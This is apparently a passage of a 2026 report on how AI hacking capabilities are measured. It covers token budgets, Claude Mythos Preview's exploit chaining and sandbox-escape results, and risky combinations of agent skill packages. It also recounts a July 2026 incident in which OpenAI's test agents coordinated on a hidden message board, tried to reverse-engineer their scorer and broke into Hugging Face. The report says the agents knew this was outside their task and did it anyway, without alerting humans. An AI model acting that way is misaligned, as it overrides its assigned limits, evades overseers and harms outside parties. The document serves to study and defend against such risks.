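| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

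The gains differed greatly from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts their gain at about 25% when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference, so the size of the starting budget cannot explain the small gain there.

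The other two benchmarks, a cyber range and a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, were hacking tests that AISI had already run under similar rules. On the suite, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks of this kind only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71.

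An attacker could easily afford such a run. AISI puts the average cost at about $10 with the 50-million-token cap, and the maximum below $60. Testers pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. Each doubling of the budget raised success by roughly the same amount, so every further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

Small token budgets cut off long tasks first. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists the longest task in the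 suite at 12 hours.

AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap so that it could compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. For example, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap.

Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. According to AISI, many models until late 2025 soon stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done, planned badly or could not recover from a mistake, and extra tokens only prolonged a failed run. On the capture-the-flag suite, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently and generally used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved. A small fixed budget therefore understates the newest models' abilities the most and makes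 progress look slower than it is. AISI's trend line for time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Extra tokens don't help every model on every hacking test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that substantially raising one model's token budget improved its results only negligibly on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks harder than InterCode-CTF. On InterCode-CTF, nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget helps most with tasks at the edge of what a model can do, and testers can't tell which those are without trying.

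### Whether the model is told that it is right

In AISI's hacking tests, the model found out whether it had completed the task but got no hints about partial progress. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of feedback on the other five benchmarks by running every task with and without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised scores by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the remaining three benchmarks, feedback had no clear effect on eventual success.

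The scores without a signal still overstate what a user could expect, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and a user who didn't know the answer would have to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

How far the high scores apply to a real attacker therefore depends on how much the attacker can check. A hacker can check a lot, because a stolen password either works or doesn't, and an agent can run that check itself thousands of times. Someone following a model's instructions for making a poison would learn of a mistake slowly and at some personal risk. Outside a test, getting the signal is risky for a hacker too, because a failed attempt may alert the network's owner. AISI ran its hacking tasks only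 with the signal, so its results don't measure how much lower the scores would be without it.

### More steps or more tries

A model can use extra tokens to take more steps in sequence, each building on the last, or to make more attempts at the same task. Only the longer sequence requires it to combine more skills.

GPT-4 Turbo's gains on buffer overflows and GPT-4o's gains on InterCode-CTF came more from scaffolds that let the model use each step's result in the next step than from retrying.

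AISI has indirect evidence for newer models. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute required thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour required millions. If success were mostly luck, agents should have solved some long tasks with very few tokens. The pattern suggests that a long task requires a minimum amount of work, although the token count for a successful run can also include failed attempts along the way.

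Evidence from outside hacking suggests a limit. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a piece of code. They tracked each run's best solution so far and compared its progress with what fresh starts would achieve. If one team makes n independent attempts and another makes m of the same quality, the first team will have the best attempt with probability n / (n + m). A team with ten times as many fresh attempts should therefore win 10 times out of 11.

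Several agents at first improved faster than they would have by starting again, so they were benefiting from their earlier work. But when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four agents were improving more slowly than that by the largest budgets, and starting again would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing puzzle, three medium-length runs beat both one long run and ten short ones with the same total budget. Strong human contestants, however, kept improving for days.

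McFadyen and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern at smaller budgets. Splitting the tokens among ten runs raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did better with a single long run. Long runs seem to help on tasks with many dependent steps, up to a length that varies with the model and the task.

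These hacking results are best classed as cases of better elicitation. The testers had already listed the tasks, such as finding a memory error and capturing a flag, and the skills involved, such as reading code and writing Python. Nobody discovered a new use for those skills. But the models had to combine them to succeed, and the original set-ups had prevented this, much as having to answer immediately had prevented GPT-3 from combining two sums.

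### Compute-equivalent gains and safety buffers

If later improvements to a scaffold are likely, a developer needs some idea of how large they might be. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for them, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a model's training computation would have to increase to raise its score as much as an enhancement, such as a new prompt or tool, does.

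In one example, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model trained to judge solutions picked the best. This beat a version of GPT-3 that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26-fold. Training the judge took about 0.05% as much computation as training the original model, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce. By the same measure, the estimated gains were more than 9-fold for chain-of-thought prompting, more than 20-fold for access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and more than 10-fold for an agent scaffold with which GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 at programming.

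Most of the gains were above 5, and training a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Many more people can therefore improve a released model than could afford to build one.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results they used may favour the enhancements. A gain can also look large simply because extra training does little for the task. The measure works worst for agents, because a model with no tools cannot operate a debugger however much it is trained, so C′ may not exist. They also did not know how the gains from several enhancements combine, though they expected diminishing returns.

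They concluded that testers should use the best enhancements available and that developers should leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. They added that a developer who monitors how customers use and extend a model, and can cut off risky uses, may need a smaller buffer. One way to create a buffer is to lower the pass mark. An early Anthropic policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

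The hacking results show how large a buffer might have to be. A tester with the original set-up would have seen GPT-4o score 31% on InterCode-CTF. If the danger threshold had been solving 80% of the tasks, only a buffer of about 50 points would have triggered protection. For GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, the tester would have had to treat a score of 2% as a warning. Buffers that wide would also catch many models that never become dangerous. Better testing reduces the buffer needed. Publishing the whole curve of scores against budget also reduces it, because a score still rising at the budget cap warrants more caution than one that levelled off long before.

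A buffer also needs a test score to start from, so it offers no protection against a harmful task that nobody thought to test.

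## How Claude Mythos Preview joined separate hacking skills into whole attacks

Developers do test their models for hacking ability, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, because of what its tests found. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before similar models became common. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

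A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Turning a vulnerability into a full exploit usually takes several stages, because a single flaw may give an attacker only a little control over a program. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what "concerned us most" in Anthropic's internal testing was Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into partial exploits, which give this limited control, and to combine those into complete attacks.

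### What Anthropic found before the announcement

A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to turn flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, and succeeded twice. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The new model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times.

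Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders cannot easily check this account, and the public code and text used to train models include a good deal about security. But if the account is right, a developer who tries only to improve a model's programming may improve its hacking too.

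Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a more detailed result from Firefox. Testers gave each model 50 kinds of crashes, and it had to judge which were worth pursuing. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, seems to have identified the same two but could not exploit them, and it did better once the testers removed them and it had to explore the others. Anthropic bases this explanation on only a few transcripts. If it is correct, a test of whether the models could spot the most promising flaws would have missed much of the difference between them.

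Anthropic's older tests had also stopped being informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench capture-the-flag tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws, it scored 83% against 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap. Neither result would have suggested a jump from 2 working exploits to 181.

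Anthropic's researchers gave the model real software and asked it to find flaws that nobody had reported. They had time because an early version had been in use inside the company since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Engineers with no formal security training also asked it to find and exploit a serious flaw overnight, and had a working exploit by morning. The testers caught this hazard partly because they had already identified the harm, but also because they tested the whole task rather than only exercises. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

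### Isolated skills and a 32-step attack

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested individual hacking skills and whole attacks separately. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI points out that even these tasks test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across several computers.

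To test a longer sequence, AISI had built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model can attack safely. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

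The averages make the two models look closer than they were, since Mythos Preview sometimes took over the network and Opus 4.6 never did. In a long chain of steps, small differences in reliability at each step tend to produce large differences in how often a model completes the chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. An improvement of about two percentage points at each step would double the number of complete attacks. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry one. But they show why a tester might see little change in separate skills just before a large change in what a model can do by combining them.

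In April, Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computing sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack such equipment. About a month later, in May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

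### Where other models got stuck

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets when it fails. It uses 41 flaws, since repaired, in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives the vulnerable version and the repair, which shows where the flaw is. It then has up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. Software checks for 16 intermediate capabilities, ranked in five tiers, so no human or model has to judge the result.

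The lowest tier only requires the model to make V8 run the flawed code, and the second requires it to trigger the flaw. The third requires partial control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from such flaws. The fourth requires getting beyond the sandbox, and the top tier requires running code of the model's choosing. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which selected models reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

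| Model | Runs flawed code | Triggers flaw | Partial control in sandbox | Gets beyond sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

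All nine models in the study could trigger at least some of the flaws. Many earlier tests measured only this ability, and such a test would have put Mythos Preview only moderately ahead of GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which automatic messages urged models to keep going or to wrap up. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 16 flaws in that version, and on 21 distinct flaws when Cheng and colleagues combined the two versions. No other model achieved full code execution without a proprietary scaffold. With OpenAI's own Codex tool, GPT-5.5 achieved it on one flaw in Lee and Brumley's paper and on two according to the public scoreboard.

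Much of this doesn't show in an average over the 16 capabilities. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports averages of 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, less than a twofold lead.

The ladder also shows that most of the difference between Mythos Preview and the other models lay in one or two hard stages that the others almost never got through, rather than in a failure to connect stages they had each mastered. Without the automatic messages, the eight public models gained partial control in 54 cases between them but got beyond the sandbox in only two, and they generally had not run out of turns. Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on 21 flaws and went on to full code execution on 18 of those. An attack needs every stage, so a model that lacks only one can become much more dangerous as soon as it acquires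 it. Knowing which stage is missing gives testers some warning of this, which a plain pass or fail would not.

Reports from companies that used the model are better evidence of joining. According to Epoch AI, both Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noted that Mythos Preview could chain several low-severity flaws into a high-severity exploit. A company that rates each flaw separately could therefore leave all of them unrepaired.

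*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader range of targets, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model gets an input that triggers it and has two hours to turn that input into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15, though Mythos Preview's instructions differed slightly from those of the other models, so the comparison is not perfectly even. The researchers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited between 25% and 29% of the exploitable flaws.

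These totals exclude 69 cases in which Mythos Preview broke into the target through a different flaw from the one it had been told to use, and 90 in which GPT-5.5 did. Sometimes a model came across a more useful flaw near the assigned one, and occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as unworkable and searched for another. Wang and colleagues excluded these cases so that they could compare models on the same flaws. But the excluded cases may matter more than the totals to someone worried about unanticipated routes to a known harm.

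### Targets that did not fight back

Mythos Preview began its attacks on AISI's ranges with access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it to, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so the results may understate what it could do.

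Wang and colleagues switched off standard protections in their main experiment, then repeated each model's successful tasks with the protections on. Mythos Preview's successes dropped from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and Opus 4.6's from 15 to none. ExploitBench kept V8's protections on throughout, but V8 is only one component of a browser, and Cheng and colleagues compare the benchmark's top tier to taking control of a single tab. Outside testers reported in Anthropic's system card that Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

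Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance at building exploits, but that the evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level in May 2026. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. This fits the results from Firefox and ExploitBench, where older models could already do much of the early work.

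### Stronger and more widely available models since April

When Anthropic announced the limited release, its researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to have models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Only weeks later, GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's first range, though it remained well behind Mythos on ExploitBench.

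Sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's general release, but this is weak evidence that its ability to build exploits is harmless, because OpenAI's default filters may have kept many users from it. The model's ExploitGym score came from runs with the safeguards switched off for approved researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned the default filters back on and used their ordinary instructions, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts to build an exploit, 88% of them before the model had used any tools.

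Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5 in June. It scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. In October, Anthropic gave more security professionals access to its strongest models' hacking abilities through a three-tier programme that includes the later Mythos 5.1.

A developer can restrict access to a model only if it keeps the model's weights private. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open ones, which anyone can download. On isolated hacking tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has few ranges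 to test on, but the difference suggests that open models may catch up on separate skills before whole attacks. AISI adds that these lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

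## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its newest models with ExploitGym, a test of 898 software flaws by Wang and colleagues. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Each agent was a copy of a model working on one task. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

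### From the first notes to the break-in

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent system had accessed some internal data and login details, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Nobody had yet said whose agent it was.

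On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and did not mention that the agents had worked as a group. The next day, Willison (2026) summarised the incident as a single model breaking out of its test to steal the answers. This summary turned out to be misleading about both the single model and the stolen answers.

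OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a fuller account on 26 August. OpenAI's was *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report, and METR's was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

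According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training. OpenAI had tried to keep many of its agents off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began adding their own, and by the end of the month some agents had also reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

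The next day, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on a new message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. On 10 July one of them found working login details for Hugging Face accounts, and on 11 July hundreds switched to attacking the company. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private code and data. Many agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

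Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research computers, where they set off another alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two incidents a day later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known until then that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### What the agents could do as a group

ExploitGym measures what one agent can do with one flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack.

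The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large token budget took over another's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, though these did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them did.

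A group of agents has an advantage because different agents can solve different stages of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has three stages and each agent has a 1% chance of solving any one of them. An agent working alone would have a one-in-a-million chance of solving all three, so if 700 agents worked separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.07%. If they shared their solutions, each stage would need to be solved by only one agent, and the group's chance of success would be about 99.7%. The real advantage is likely to be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things and an agent still has to understand and reuse what another has found.

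METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example involves the test's scoring. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch what the scorer does next. Agents with little budget left agreed to submit early and arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others afterwards. Even a more skilled agent could not have done this alone, because it would have stopped running before the information arrived. Other agents pressured volunteers who hesitated, in one case arguing that the result would save hundreds of others.

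METR is less sure about the other milestones, because it did not run experiments on how hard they were. The agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one, and METR acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted them.

The evidence that the agents could do more as a group than individually is good for their research into the scorer but weaker for the attack on Hugging Face. METR's list of milestones does not include the break-in. In METR's timeline, different agents carried out different stages of it, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of steps to one instance of the research model. If that is right, a single run might have got a long way by itself. OpenAI also writes that pooling took the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Nobody has published a comparison in which the same agents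 attempt the same tasks without a message board.

### What the agents were after

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on 9 July for full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

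To study motive, METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign an agent several motives. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%.

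These figures are rough because METR did not check the classifications carefully and often found the two main motives hard to tell apart. For most of its analysis, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could examine, could remove non-public information from METR's report, and had already locked away the research model, so METR could not run it. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither reports any sign that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face.

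### A new combination, an unmeasured propensity or a faulty test

OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents through an approved tool, and was now testing the model's hacking ability. Nobody had tested hacking and collaboration together. Under the rule set out earlier, this counts as a new combination of skills, although the skills were spread across many copies of a model. ExploitGym could not have revealed the combination, because each agent had its own task and score. To find it in advance, testers would have had to deliberately let agents work together inside a network secure enough to contain them all.

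This explanation accounts for the scale of the attack better than for the attack itself. The agents' ability to hack was not very surprising, since OpenAI's July statement cites AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, many-step attacks. Their willingness to use that ability on an outside company needs a separate explanation.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI had overlooked a propensity. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then did it anyway. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A few agents refused to take part.

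OpenAI did not build a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task until after the incident. In early results, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold, which suggests that ability was not the main factor. There had also been earlier warning signs. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems and shared things with one another without permission, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

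The test environment was also faulty. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found a lower share, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), that none of its models had ever solved, perhaps because its scorer also accepted answers reached in other ways. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. One reader argued in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong that ExploitGym was itself a significant cause and that testers should stop using it.

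But retiring ExploitGym would not be enough. OpenAI traces one of the earliest attempts to get around its restrictions, on 8 May, to an agent that had been asked to complete a spreadsheet. That task was also impossible, because it required files the agent could not reach. This supports the view that impossible tasks lead agents to look for other ways to succeed, but it also shows that such tasks occur outside hacking tests. OpenAI says it cannot easily rule them out when training at such a large scale, and users will presumably set some by accident.

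OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The messages, at least, do not seem to have been rare. Agents had built a message board in May, and after OpenAI erased it, they started two more in July. The second July board came about five hours after the first, from an agent that did not know the first existed.

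Of the three explanations, the agents' propensity to go beyond their assigned targets seems the most important. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere, and the board let them pool what they found, but agents without that propensity would not have attacked Hugging Face even under those conditions.

### A hazard that appeared during testing

The model that carried out most of the attack had not been released, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the filters that apply to customers. The harm came from a test meant to help prevent such harm. Similar harm could occur when a company uses a model only for its own work, if the model can reach other systems.

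Some of the conditions that made this capability test informative also made it dangerous. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to avoid hiding what the models could do, and it gave some agents far more tokens than its customers can use. A large token budget keeps a test from understating a model's abilities, but it also gives agents more time to find a way out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they reasoned more.

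OpenAI already had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but had not used it in these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring in all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not it plans to release them.

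## Agent add-ons that are safe alone and risky together

OpenAI's agents pooled what separate copies of a model had found, but users can combine abilities with much less effort by installing add-ons in a single agent. One kind of add-on, the skill package, is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that equips an agent for a particular job, such as filling in PDF forms. Developers usually call it a "skill", which is easily confused with the abilities a model learns in training. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), an agent reads the name and description of every installed package when it starts, then opens the full instructions of any that seem relevant to its task. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, so the same package can work in different companies' agents.

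People share packages through public registries such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, the scaffold used in the App Store trial. ClawHub held more than 65,000 packages in June 2026, according to Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*. ClawHub scans each submitted package, and Anthropic advises users to audit any package from a less trusted source before using it, but both checks look at one package at a time.

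An agent, however, can use all its packages together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who installs a research assistant that can only read files and a helper that can only send data out. Neither package can leak a file on its own, so a reviewer of either one would find nothing to object to. An agent with both can read a file with one and send it out with the other. Under the rule set out earlier, installing the packages counts as a change to the tools after testing, but the user makes this change and nobody is responsible for testing the agent again.

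### Three capabilities and one rule

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking each part of a system separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. The proof needs only three capabilities, which Spera labels with letters, and one rule. In the file example, the capabilities are reading a private file, sending data out, and leaking the file, which is forbidden. The rule is that anyone who has the first two capabilities also has the third.

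To find everything an agent can reach, start with the capabilities it has and apply the rule until nothing new appears. If cl(X) stands for everything reachable from X, then

cl({read}) = {read}

cl({send}) = {send}

cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

An agent that can only read and an agent that can only send each pass a safety check. Neither meets the rule's conditions alone, but together they can reach the forbidden capability.

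Engineers often draw capabilities as a map of arrows, where each arrow means that one capability is enough by itself to provide another. Such a map can't show that "read" and "send" provide "leak" only when combined. An arrow from "read" to "leak" would mark every agent that can open a file as able to leak, but with no arrow to "leak", an agent that can both read and send would look safe. Spera acknowledges that someone could add an artificial point for "read and send", but they would first have to realise that this combination matters.

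The mathematics is simple, and Spera notes that security researchers have studied the same effect for decades. The theorem shows that combining harmless parts can produce a harmful system, but not how often this happens in practice. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks involving several tools included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once, but such steps can be harmless. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The theorem also takes the rules as given, so without the rule about leaking, the same calculation would classify the combined agent as safe.

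### How many pairs of real packages are risky

Wang and colleagues (a different team from ExploitGym's) used their system SkillReact to measure how often packages that appear safe alone are risky together. They downloaded 1,520 packages from ClawHub and scanned the text and code of each for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data out, using login details and starting programs. They also listed ten dangerous combinations of these capabilities. More than half of the packages, 869, had a dangerous combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of those (22.25%), the two packages together had a dangerous combination.

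That figure includes many false alarms, because the researchers designed the scanner to miss as little as possible. It treats a web address in a package's code as a sign of sending data out, and it can treat the phrase "no API keys needed" as a sign of using login details. A human auditor therefore checked 200 flagged items, 20 for each dangerous combination. An item is one pair of packages matched with one combination, and a pair can match several. The auditor upheld an item if both packages really had the flagged powers and the harm was plausible.

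| Dangerous combination | Flagged pairs | Upheld by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data out | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Read environment settings, send data out | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Use login details, send data out | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Use login details, read files, send data out | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |
| Read system information, send data out | 2,968 | 3 of 20 |
| Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
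| Four rarer combinations | 2,654 | 10 of 80 |

After weighting each combination by how common it is, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of flagged items are real risks, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The estimate depends heavily on plain file leaks (the top row), which make up 43% of all flagged items. The auditor upheld only two of the 20 file leaks sampled. Because that sample is so small, the true share of file leaks that are real risks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

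The audit was also not fully independent, because two language models judged all 200 items first and the single auditor saw their verdicts before deciding. The models agreed on 159 items, and the auditor never overruled them on these. Either the models were right every time or their verdicts influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call for a second auditor and a blind check.

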